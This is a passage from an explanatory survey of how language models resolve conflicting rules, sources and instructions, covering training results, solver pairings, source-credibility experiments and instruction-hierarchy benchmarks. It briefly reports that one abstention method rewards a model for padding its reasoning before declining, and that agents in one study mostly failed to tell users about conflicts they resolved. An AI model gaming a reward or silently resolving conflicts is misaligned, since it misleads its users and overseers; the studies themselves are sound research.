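If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training shifts the model toward the right ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The researchers therefore favored combinations of task and level that the model solved about half the time.

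Training ran for 200 steps and used 57,600 answers, all to newly generated questions from levels 1 to 12. The researchers then tested the model on 1,440 held-out questions.

| Held-out questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Construction tasks | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Levels 1–12, combinations of task and level not used in training | 15.5% | 45.2% |
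| Levels 13–15 | 6.2% | 38.4% |

The last two rows show that the model did more than memorize the kinds of problem it was trained on. But all the questions came from the same generators, and BERT's near-perfect scores on new Alice puzzles showed that success on such questions can guarantee little.

Part of the improvement came from the trained model exceeding the length limit less often, on 0.8% of the held-out questions compared with 9.9% for the untrained model. This does not explain most of the 55.6-point gain on construction tasks, because 43.2 points would remain even if every cut-off answer from the untrained model had been correct.

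The gap between construction and analysis is harder to interpret. After training, the model could change a theory to defeat a given claim in 89.7% of cases, up from 15.0%, but it labeled every claim correctly in only 33.9% of status questions. Construction tasks accept any change that works, while a status question has only one correct set of labels. The model may have learned a few reliable ways to defeat or rescue a claim that work even when it misjudges other parts of the theory.

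The model failed every question that required adding preferences under weakest-link, both before and after training. During training, the program rewarded only 1 of its 2,480 attempts at this task, compared with 2,325 of 2,512 under last-link, so the model had almost no successes to learn from. Fine-tuning on worked solutions might avoid this problem, because the model would not have to find a correct answer first.

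Training also improved the model's accuracy on status questions more under last-link than under weakest-link. On 60 theories written for last-link, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 55.0%. On the same theories with weakest-link as the stated principle, it rose only from 20.0% to 30.0%. If the model had learned a general skill at weighing ranked arguments, the two gains should have been closer.

### What carried over to other tests

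ArgGYM's questions are mostly in symbols, so tests in ordinary English better show how general the new skill is. The researchers calculated the changes in the table before rounding.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA, all versions | 92.8% | 93.9% | +1.1 |
| BoardgameQA, depth 1 | 96.0% | 94.8% | −1.2 |
| BoardgameQA, depth 3 | 88.9% | 93.3% | +4.4 |
| BoardgameQA, highest rate of conflict | 91.5% | 93.7% | +2.2 |
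| BoardgameQA, two labels, depth 1 | 94.1% | 89.2% | −4.9 |
| LogicNMR | 94.1% | 95.5% | +1.4 |
| Belief-R | 49.9% | 49.6% | −0.3 |
| LogicBench, questions about priority | 75.0% | 68.8% | −6.3 |

The best evidence that the model learned a transferable skill is the result at depth 3, where the error rate fell from 11.1% to 6.7% on questions with different wording and a simpler precedence rule than those in training. BoardgameQA scores also improved more on versions with more conflicts or distractors. The overall gain is small partly because the model was already right more than 90% of the time.

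On the easiest questions, the one-step version with only two labels, the error rate instead nearly doubled, from 5.9% to 10.8%. Deveci and colleagues report this increase without explaining it.

BoardgameQA accuracy also peaked halfway through training, at 94.9%, then fell to 93.9% by the end. During the second half, the score on held-out ArgGYM questions rose from 44.4% to 53.3%. The later training therefore seems to have mostly improved performance on the kinds of task in ArgGYM.

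The score on Belief-R hardly changed, and the trained model correctly revised its answer in only 1.6% of the cases that required a revision. The expected answers on Belief-R depend on how a reader understands "necessarily", so training on formal theories may not have changed how the model interprets the question.

The decline on LogicBench's questions about priority is surprising, because ArgGYM trains models to use priorities. The drop is about five questions out of 80, with a 95% interval from a loss of 12.5 points to a loss of 0.4. These questions are one of LogicBench's eight types of yes-or-no questions about defaults and exceptions, so a drop this large in one type could be luck. But a small real loss is plausible, because scores also fell by 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and by 2.0 points across all eight types.

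All of these results come from one model and one training run. The finished model scored between 52.2% and 54.0% in three tests on the held-out ArgGYM questions, but that range measures only how much its answers vary between tests. A second training run might produce a different pattern of gains and losses.

Anyone reporting a score on a test that resembles the training material should therefore disclose the resemblance. On ArgGYM's fixed set of questions, the trained 4B model scored 52.7%, compared with 45.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That lead does not justify choosing the small model for all kinds of work with conflicting sources, because its gains elsewhere were modest and uneven.

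### An earlier attempt to teach models when to decline

Training can also aim to make a model admit that it cannot solve a problem. In *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024) used BoardgameQA to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model of that period, to do this. They wanted fewer confident wrong answers without needless replies of "I don't know".

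In BoardgameQA, the label "unknown" means that the theory neither proves nor disproves the statement, so it can be a wrong answer. Models overused that label in Kazemi and colleagues' deeper version of the dataset. Letting them answer "I don't know" instead would give them a more accurate way to report a failed search.

The method builds on expert iteration, in which a model writes many answers, keeps mostly the good ones, trains on them and repeats the process. Zhao and colleagues gave a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The reward for declining depended on n, the number of reasoning steps the model had written first:

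reward for declining = (1 − e^(−c₂(n − c₁))) / (1 + e^(−c₂(n − c₁)))

Here c₁ is the number of steps at which declining earns zero reward, and c₂ controls how fast the reward changes around that point. At the start, c₁ is the model's average number of steps, and c₂ is set so that the reward is 0.9 at two standard deviations above the average. With an average of 10 steps and a standard deviation of 2, declining after 6 steps would earn −0.9, after 10 steps 0, and after 14 steps 0.9. The procedure then adjusts c₁ to seek the best balance between being right and being willing to answer.

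Converted to counts per 1,000 BoardgameQA questions, the published percentages come to roughly these figures:

| Training method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 602 | 398 | 0 |
| Expert iteration | 678 | 322 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then training to express doubt | 552 | 135 | 313 |
| Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration | 597 | 109 | 294 |

Zhao and colleagues' method was less accurate (59.7%) than ordinary expert iteration (67.8%) and no more accurate than fine-tuning, but when the model did answer, it was right 84.5% of the time. Compared with ordinary expert iteration, it gave 81 fewer correct answers and 213 fewer wrong ones. If a correct answer scores 1 and declining scores 0, the method scores higher than ordinary expert iteration whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 81/213, or about 0.38. A fair comparison therefore also needs the share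 of questions that each model declined, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

The method treats longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty, which gives a model some incentive to pad its reasoning before it declines. Zhao and colleagues also found that the model sometimes declined after reaching the right answer. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since Qwen3.5-4B gets more than 90% on BoardgameQA without training for it. Most later tests in this family don't let a model decline, though, so they still count an honest admission of failure as an error.

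### Handing the conflict to a solver

Instead of training a model to settle conflicts, a developer can give that step to a program that never misapplies a rule. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, paired five models with a solver for answer set programming, a formal language designed for rules with exceptions. Their system works in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and a short guide to the language, then writes a program.
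2. The solver runs the program and returns its conclusions or an error message.
3. The model either accepts the result or rewrites the program, up to ten times.

The frog question, in which R2 outranks R1, could be written as the following program, where ":-" means "if" and "not" means "it cannot be derived that".

```
money(frog,81).  money(dog,3).  money(lion,48).
r1_applies :- money(frog,F), money(dog,D), money(lion,L), F > D+L.
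r2_applies :- frog_attacks_fields.
builds :- r1_applies, not r2_applies.
does_not_build :- r2_applies.
```

No line establishes an attack, so the solver cannot derive that R2 applies. It concludes that the frog builds the power plant, as BoardgameQA's definition requires.

The solver follows this program exactly, including any mistakes in it. A model might reverse the preference and let R1 block R2. The answer to the original question would still be "builds", so nobody would notice. But if the facts also included an attack on the fields, the faulty program would give the wrong answer.

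Missing background knowledge causes a different error. For example, if the model leaves out the fact that Montreal is in Canada, the solver may return "unknown", or it may apply a lower-ranked rule because it lacks the fact needed to apply the preferred one.

Errors that stop a program from running are easier to repair than errors in what its rules mean. Ishay and Lee classified the errors that four reasoning models made on logic-grid and Sudoku puzzles. Without revisions, 360 of 610 faulty programs failed to run. After revisions, only 18 of the 258 remaining faulty programs failed to run, while 231 ran but gave a wrong solution or none. An error message points to a misplaced symbol, but the solver cannot detect that a valid rule misstates the original text.

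The model has to catch such mistakes itself, and some models do this much better than others. Across all the tests, 5.1% of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, compared with 37.3% for DeepSeek V3, the only one of the five models without reasoning training.

### How the pairings compare with models alone

Ishay and Lee gave each model the same 200 BoardgameQA questions with and without the solver.

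| Model | Alone | With solver, first program | With solver, after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8% | 78.0% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.0% | 65.5% | 94.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.2% | 51.5% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.0% | 53.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.3% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Average | 84.7% | 57.6% | 82.4% |

On average, the solver did not help, but it raised the combined accuracy of the four reasoning models from 88.0% to 92.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 and the loss for DeepSeek V3 are too large for the choice of questions to explain. The other two differences could be chance.

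Every model scored lower with its first program than when it answered without the solver. Writing a correct program was evidently harder for these models than answering the question, and they needed revisions to catch up. While revising, a model can compare the solver's answer with its own reading of the problem and rewrite the program if the two disagree. The final score may therefore partly reflect the model's own reasoning.

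The solver helped much more on MultiLogicNMR, where a theory can have several acceptable sets of conclusions. Average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 90.5% on sceptical questions and from 52.9% to 81.0% on credulous ones. Ishay and Lee suggest that BoardgameQA is easier for a model without a solver because the text states the priorities and leads to a single set of conclusions. They add that the models may have seen BoardgameQA's questions in training.

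A solver should also help with very long BoardgameQA proofs, since it can search them without losing earlier steps. Ishay and Lee report only one number for all 200 questions, so we can't tell from their results whether the benefit grows with proof depth.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of solver. Ishay and Lee repeated the experiment with an SMT solver, which uses monotonic logic, and gave the models no guide to either solver's language. Average accuracy was 60.1% with the SMT solver and 82.1% with answer set programming. SMT has no direct way to express "it cannot be derived that the frog attacks". It can express "the frog does not attack", but that does not follow from the text, so a literal translation leaves the Type2 conflict unsettled and the answer "unknown".

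The pairings with SMT answered "unknown" to 72.5% of the questions, although that is the correct label for only about a third. Their overall accuracy was 60.1%. Even if they got every truly unknown question right, at least 26.8 of the 27.5 percentage points of definite answers must have been correct. Their definite answers were therefore almost always right, and nearly all their errors were needless "unknowns". A model working alone might overuse "unknown" because its search was incomplete, but here the logic was unsuited to the task.

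Another design gives the solver a narrower job. In LLM-ASPIC+ (Fang and colleagues, 2026), as Deveci and colleagues describe it, a language model applies general rules to particular cases (grounding) and does the reasoning, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts. The model doesn't have to express a preference as program code, because ASPIC+ has preferences built in. But the component can weigh only the arguments it receives, so a conflicting argument that the model overlooks has no effect. Someone also has to choose between last-link and weakest-link, which can lead to opposite answers, as the example of the burst pipe at the library showed.

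A score for any of these pairings measures the whole system, including the solver, the guide and the number of revisions. It does not reliably predict how the model would do without them, since DeepSeek R1 scored almost 11 points higher with the solver and DeepSeek V3 more than 27 points lower. But the pairing does produce a program that a person can read and test. In the frog program, one line shows which rule overrides the other, and anyone can add an attack on the fields, rerun the program and see whether the answer changes as it should.

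## Ranked sources in ordinary documents and instructions

A solver can settle a conflict only after someone has written down the rules and the preferences between them, and ordinary documents seldom come with either. Two web pages may give different dates for the same event, with nothing on either page to show which to believe. A source can also be reliable on some subjects and not others. A library's website, for example, is a good guide to its opening hours but perhaps not to the history of its building. BoardgameQA avoids this difficulty because each of its preferences ranks two particular rules, whereas a preference for one website over another applies to everything on both.

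A model may also have learned an answer in training. The date the *Titanic* set sail probably appears many times in its training text, so the model can give the right date without weighing the sources, or reject a correct source that contradicts what it learned. Invented facts, such as whether the frog builds a power plant, avoid this problem because nobody can know the answer before reading the question.

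A model can therefore go wrong for more reasons than in a rule puzzle. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgment. BoardgameQA supplies the ranking, so the benchmark can detect only failures to apply it.

### Conflicting search results

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, measured how often an ordinary web search returns conflicting answers. They took 1,510 factual questions that an earlier dataset labels as unambiguous, ran each through Google and kept up to ten results. A paid annotator then worked out what answer each result would give on its own. With aᵢ for the answer based only on result i, a question has conflicting results if:

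aᵢ ≠ aⱼ for some i and j

About 25% of the questions met this condition. In one example, a search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned three answers: July 2, 2011; June 17, 2003; and the end of the 2010s.

This definition is looser than logical contradiction. A result containing the release date of a different album counts as a conflict if a reader could mistake that date for the answer. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because only one annotator read each question. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions and preferred the same answer as the annotator in 88% of them.

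The annotators also explained why they chose one answer over another, most often because more results supported it. They relied on the trustworthiness of the source and their own common sense too, and less often on the date of publication. Only 29% of the questions with conflicts had an answer that at least half of the results supported, so the best-supported answer usually lacked a majority.

Liu and colleagues gave three models the questions, the search results and one worked example. The table shows how often a model's answer matched the annotator's word for word. The researchers name GPT-4o in their tables but the smaller GPT-4o-mini in their description of the experiment.

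| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with an instruction to follow the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0% | 42.5% | 44.9% |

The percentages imply that 207 test questions had conflicts, so the instruction to follow the majority changed the number of correct answers by only four or five. Restricting the results to trusted websites did not help either.

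Conflicts may not explain the whole gap between the first two columns. Questions that begin with "how" led to conflicting results almost 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for "who" questions, and "how" questions may be harder even without conflicts. A better-controlled experiment kept 3,610 other questions fixed and replaced the correct answer in some of the search results with another name of the same type. When the researchers altered half the results, Phi-3's accuracy fell by about four points, from 30% to 26%, which is less than half the 9.5-point gap in the table.

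Annotators often followed the majority, so a model that does the same will tend to agree with them even when the most common answer is wrong, as in the library example, where two map services repeated an outdated closing time.

### Choosing what kind of answer to give

Some conflicts in search results can't be resolved in favor of one source. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) focused on controversial questions, where a fair answer may have to report both sides. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 queries of several kinds and specified a suitable response for each kind. Two annotators labeled each query separately and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

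The table gives the share of suitable responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the correct type of conflict added to it.

| Type | Queries | Suitable response | Ordinary prompt | Type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers | 83.3% | 94.7% |
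| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarize the debate neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Use the current or reliable answer | 74.2% | 80.3% |

When sources conflict because some are outdated, the response should favor the newer ones. One query is how many people have visited the International Space Station. A good response gives 279, the figure for March 2024, and may add that older sources have lower numbers. A response that presents 258 and 279 as competing views fails, even though it includes the right number.

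Telling the models the type of conflict raised the share of suitable responses by about 24 percentage points on average. This information serves partly the same purpose as a stated preference in BoardgameQA. When the models had to identify the type themselves, the best was right only 65.3% of the time. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding how to treat a conflict, before any ranking is applied.

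These scores depend on judgments by annotators and a language model. The annotators decided, for example, whether two statements were rival opinions or parts of one answer by asking whether the same person could agree with both. The language model then marked the responses, and it agreed with human markers on 89 of 100 examples. Only five queries involved misinformation, so the results hardly test whether models can reject a false source.

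### Changing the source but not the claim

Real web pages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference influenced a model. Several experiments keep the claim fixed and change only its date, its source or the number of times it appears.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put artificial publication dates in front of unchanged passages and asked seven models to rank the passages for a search query. All seven moved passages with recent dates up the list. The average date of the top ten shifted forward by as much as 4.78 years, and some passages moved by up to 95 places. The effect was smaller in larger models. Favoring recent pages makes sense for closing times, but a recent date matters little for a page about the causes of the First World War. The models only ranked passages, so the experiment does not show how often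 a date would change an answer.

Repetition can outweigh the identity of the source. Schuster and colleagues, whose 13 models generally favored government agencies over social media users, tested whether this came from counting sources or from seeing the same text twice. An agency supported one answer and social media users supported the other, in three arrangements:

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift in the models' preference |
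|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above one copy | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |

When the social media answer was printed twice, every model came to favor it, even when both copies came from the same user. When it was printed once but attributed to two named users, the models still preferred the agency's answer. A careful reader would be swayed more by a second user than by a second copy, because only the second user might add evidence.

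Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. When Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and also gave it a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell by about 79%. All of these models had to choose an answer immediately, so reasoning models might be less susceptible.

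In the same experiments, Schuster and colleagues also asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. The answer usually agreed with the preference the model had shown when resolving conflicts, but in 38 of 195 comparisons, the model clearly preferred one source when asked and the other when resolving conflicts.

### Stated reliability

A tester can also state a source's reliability as a percentage. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributes a wrong answer to a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. By the paper's measure of susceptibility, Gemma's rate of following the wrong answer rose with the stated reliability, from 1.3% to 8.8% to 58.6%. Claude's rates were 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed comparatively little.

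A higher rate is not necessarily a fault. The model is not told that the tester has picked a wrong answer, and a source that is right 90% of the time deserves some weight. How much weight is too much depends on how confident the model was beforehand.

Probability theory gives an exact standard. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares models with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a question has four options and a source with reliability r recommends option B. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a reader should multiply the odds of B by:

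3r / (1 − r)

For a reader who starts with a 10% chance that B is correct, the results are:

| Stated reliability | Odds multiplied by | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 27 | 75% |

A source with 25% reliability does no better than guessing, so its advice should not affect a model's answer. A source with 0% reliability is always wrong, so a model should rule out the option it recommends. The two models tested, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, nevertheless moved toward the recommended option in both cases. They moved further for a source with 1% reliability than for one with 5%. Mentioning an option seems to have made the models more likely to choose it, despite the explicit warning about the source.

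### The appearance of evidence

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, changed how one source in a workplace chat presented its evidence. Four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model had to give a single estimate. The researchers measured the pull of the source under study with this ratio:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

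A value of 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources, and 1 means it adopted this source's figure. In one printed example, the other estimates were around 82% and an analyst claimed 49%. The model estimated 52% to 55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

The analyst had backed the claim with a margin of error that was impossibly small for the study's sample of 2,400. The range should have been about four percentage points wide, but the analyst gave one of 0.06 points. The model noted in its reasoning that this looked suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

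This was typical of the six models. When a source disagreed with all the others, adding valid statistics to a description of its method increased its influence, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. Yet when the models reviewed the customer claim by itself, they identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time. They struggled to detect some other errors even in isolation, so some failures in the chat involved errors the models could not reliably detect.

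Prompts that asked models to check statistics reduced trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones, and Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced only blanket skepticism. The effect on GPT-5.4 looks more selective. With a checklist naming the exact errors, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid statistics fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. But few users could write such a checklist, because they would need to know the errors in advance.

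The order of the sources can also affect which one a model follows. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory sources of unequal trustworthiness in random order, and no model consistently followed the more trustworthy one. Llama models favored whichever source came earlier, and GPT-4o often favored the last. Gemma models and o3-mini were usually unaffected by order but still made mistakes.

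### When developers and users disagree

Instructions, like facts, can conflict. Developers who build products on a language model usually give it standing instructions in a system message, while users make their requests in user messages. A developer might ask for replies in English, for example, and a user might ask for French. The rules OpenAI published for its models in 2024 gave the developer's instructions precedence in such conflicts.

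*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 test examples based on this ranking, extended to include earlier conversation and the output of software tools. Some concern security, but others involve only formatting or everyday language tasks. In one example, the system message contains an instruction to extract the verbs from a text, and the user message contains a request for a Spanish translation. The table compares scores on three tasks under two conditions, one with all the instructions compatible and in a single message, and the other with a user message that conflicted with the system message.

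| Model | Formatting: compatible, conflict | Extraction: compatible, conflict | Classification: compatible, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0%, 49.5% | 90.0%, 77.2% | 100%, 99.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.4%, 35.8% | 74.9%, 53.7% | 100%, 99.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9%, 10.8% | 84.9%, 2.3% | 100%, 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.3%, 14.3% | 89.1%, 0% | 100%, 6.2% |

The models could do the tasks, so most of the drop in scores came from following the wrong instruction. Strict wording also influenced them, although it has no bearing on rank. On the extraction task, the average score was 31.8% when both instructions were worded mildly. It fell to 9.3% when only the user's instruction was strict, and rose to 37.1% when only the developer's was.

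Adding a general statement of the ranking to the system message made no noticeable difference. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, had more success by labeling individual instructions. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as all capitals versus all lowercase, or at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. They ranked each requirement above its opposite in turn and used a program to check the responses.

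The table shows how often models met only the higher-ranking requirement. In the middle column, a sentence in the user message stated which requirement had priority. In the last column, the prompt also labeled the requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2".

| Model | System message alone | Priority stated | Priority stated and requirements labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 21.5% | 52.4% |
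| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 19.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 40.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 46.9% | 75.1% |

A model that always wrote in lowercase would score 50% on that pair, because lowercase is the higher-ranking requirement half the time. With the system message alone, every model's overall score was below 50%. Geng and colleagues found such habits when they put both requirements in the user message with no ranking. All six models favored lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. The models differed on word count, with Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoring fewer than 50 words and Llama-3.1-8B favoring at least 300.

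The labeled version resembles BoardgameQA, which names its rules and states a preference between two of them. With the general statement in *IHEval*, the model must first detect the conflict and trace each instruction to its source before it can apply the ranking. These extra steps may be why labels helped so much, although the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

A model's habits and the order of the instructions can also make it appear to prioritize the developer's instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about language, format and style. Each pair was tested once with the instructions split between the system and user messages, and once with both in the user message. The difference shows how much putting an instruction in the system message affects whether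 the model follows it.

Eight models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of the conflicts, although all of them followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system message, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. For two of the models, the source made almost no difference. A general claim about whether language models follow the system message would therefore be wrong for some of them.

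### Ranks written beside the instructions

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from *IHEval*'s) puts an explicit rank beside every instruction. Its test, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks, about half of them programming problems. Each programming problem comes with 12 style instructions, each with its own rank. Lower numbers win. If an instruction with rank 5 asks for two-space indentation, one with rank 2 asks for four spaces, and one with rank 9 asks for tabs, the code should use four spaces. A program works out which instructions win and checks most of the results.

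Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. To pass a programming task, a model must write working code and follow all six winning style instructions. If its errors were independent, a model that followed each instruction 90% of the time would follow all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A model can therefore have a low score even if it resolves most individual conflicts correctly.

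More conflicts made the tasks harder. The researchers kept the number of winning instructions fixed and added lower-ranking ones, going from no conflicts to as many as 11. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. As in BoardgameQA, the versions with more conflicts were also longer, so the extra text may explain part of the decline.

GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. But the models were also influenced by the exact priority numbers, when only their order should have mattered. In a version of the test where higher numbers win, changing the numbers by up to three without changing their order reversed the pass or fail result on between 3.7% and 17.1% of the programming tasks. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

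Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested the same kinds of conflict with and without a stated ranking. A model received a stored memory about the user and a written procedure from the developer. In one case, the memory gave an old server address for publishing software, while the procedure required a new one. The table shows how often models followed the procedure in conflicts over facts, such as the server address, and over reply format.

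| Model | Facts: no ranking | Facts: procedure ranked first | Format: no ranking | Format: procedure ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 41% | 39% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 87% | 32% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% | 100% | 87% | 97% |

A model can follow either the procedure or the memory without error unless the prompt ranks the procedure first, in which case it should follow the procedure every time. With that ranking, GPT-OSS-20B came close to full compliance, while Llama-3.1-8B still followed the memory in most of the factual conflicts. Each figure comes from 13 scenarios, each run three times, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

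Without a ranking, all three models followed the procedure more often in factual conflicts when the procedure came directly before the task. Users would seldom have learned of a conflict, since 89% of responses across all the study's runs, which also covered other kinds of conflict, did not mention one. The study sorted responses with a keyword rule that may have missed some disclosures, but well over half of the runs contained only a command to a software tool and no text.

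### How these tests compare with rule puzzles

The tests differ in how firmly anyone can call an answer right:

| Test | What fixes the right answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Stated preferences and a formal definition | Whether another definition would suit the case better |
| ManyIH-Bench | Stated ranks | Whether the ranks are sensible |
| *IHEval* and *Control Illusion* | The convention that developers outrank users, or a stated priority | Whether the developer should win in a given case |
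| *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* | Bayes' rule and a stated reliability | How sure the model was beforehand, and how the source makes mistakes |
| Liu and colleagues' search questions | One annotator's choice | Whether the annotator was right |
| Cattan and colleagues' search queries | Annotators' labels and a model's marks | What response people would want |
| Schuster and colleagues' invented facts | Nothing, as both answers are equally plausible | Which source deserves trust |

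Even the tests with computed answers differ in the reasoning they require. In ManyIH-Bench, every instruction applies unconditionally, so a model can follow the highest-ranking one in each conflict. This strategy fails on BoardgameQA's Type2 conflicts.

Real instructions can also contain Type2 conflicts. Suppose a developer's instruction is "If the customer asks for a refund, reply formally", and a lower-ranking instruction is "Reply casually". When a customer asks about opening hours, the reply should be casual, because the condition of the higher-ranking instruction is not met. A test in which every instruction always applies cannot show whether a model would get this right.

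None of these studies gave the same models both rule puzzles and conflicts in ordinary documents or instructions, so none measured whether skill at one carries over to the other. Some models appear in separate studies. Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.3% on BoardgameQA in Deveci and colleagues' comparison but only 4.1% on ManyIH-Bench, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.5% and 6.6% on the same two tests. A high score on the puzzles therefore does not guarantee a high score on ranked instructions. But ManyIH-Bench also requires working code or long written responses, and one missed instruction fails the whole task, so the gap does not measure how well the models apply a ranking.

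A direct comparison would give the same model the same conflict in three forms. For the library, the first version would have two rules and a preference between them. The second would have the two notices and a sentence explaining that newer notices override older ones, and the third would have only the dated notices. A model that failed only on the third would have trouble choosing a ranking. If it also failed on the second, the problem would more likely be turning ordinary text into claims that it can rank.
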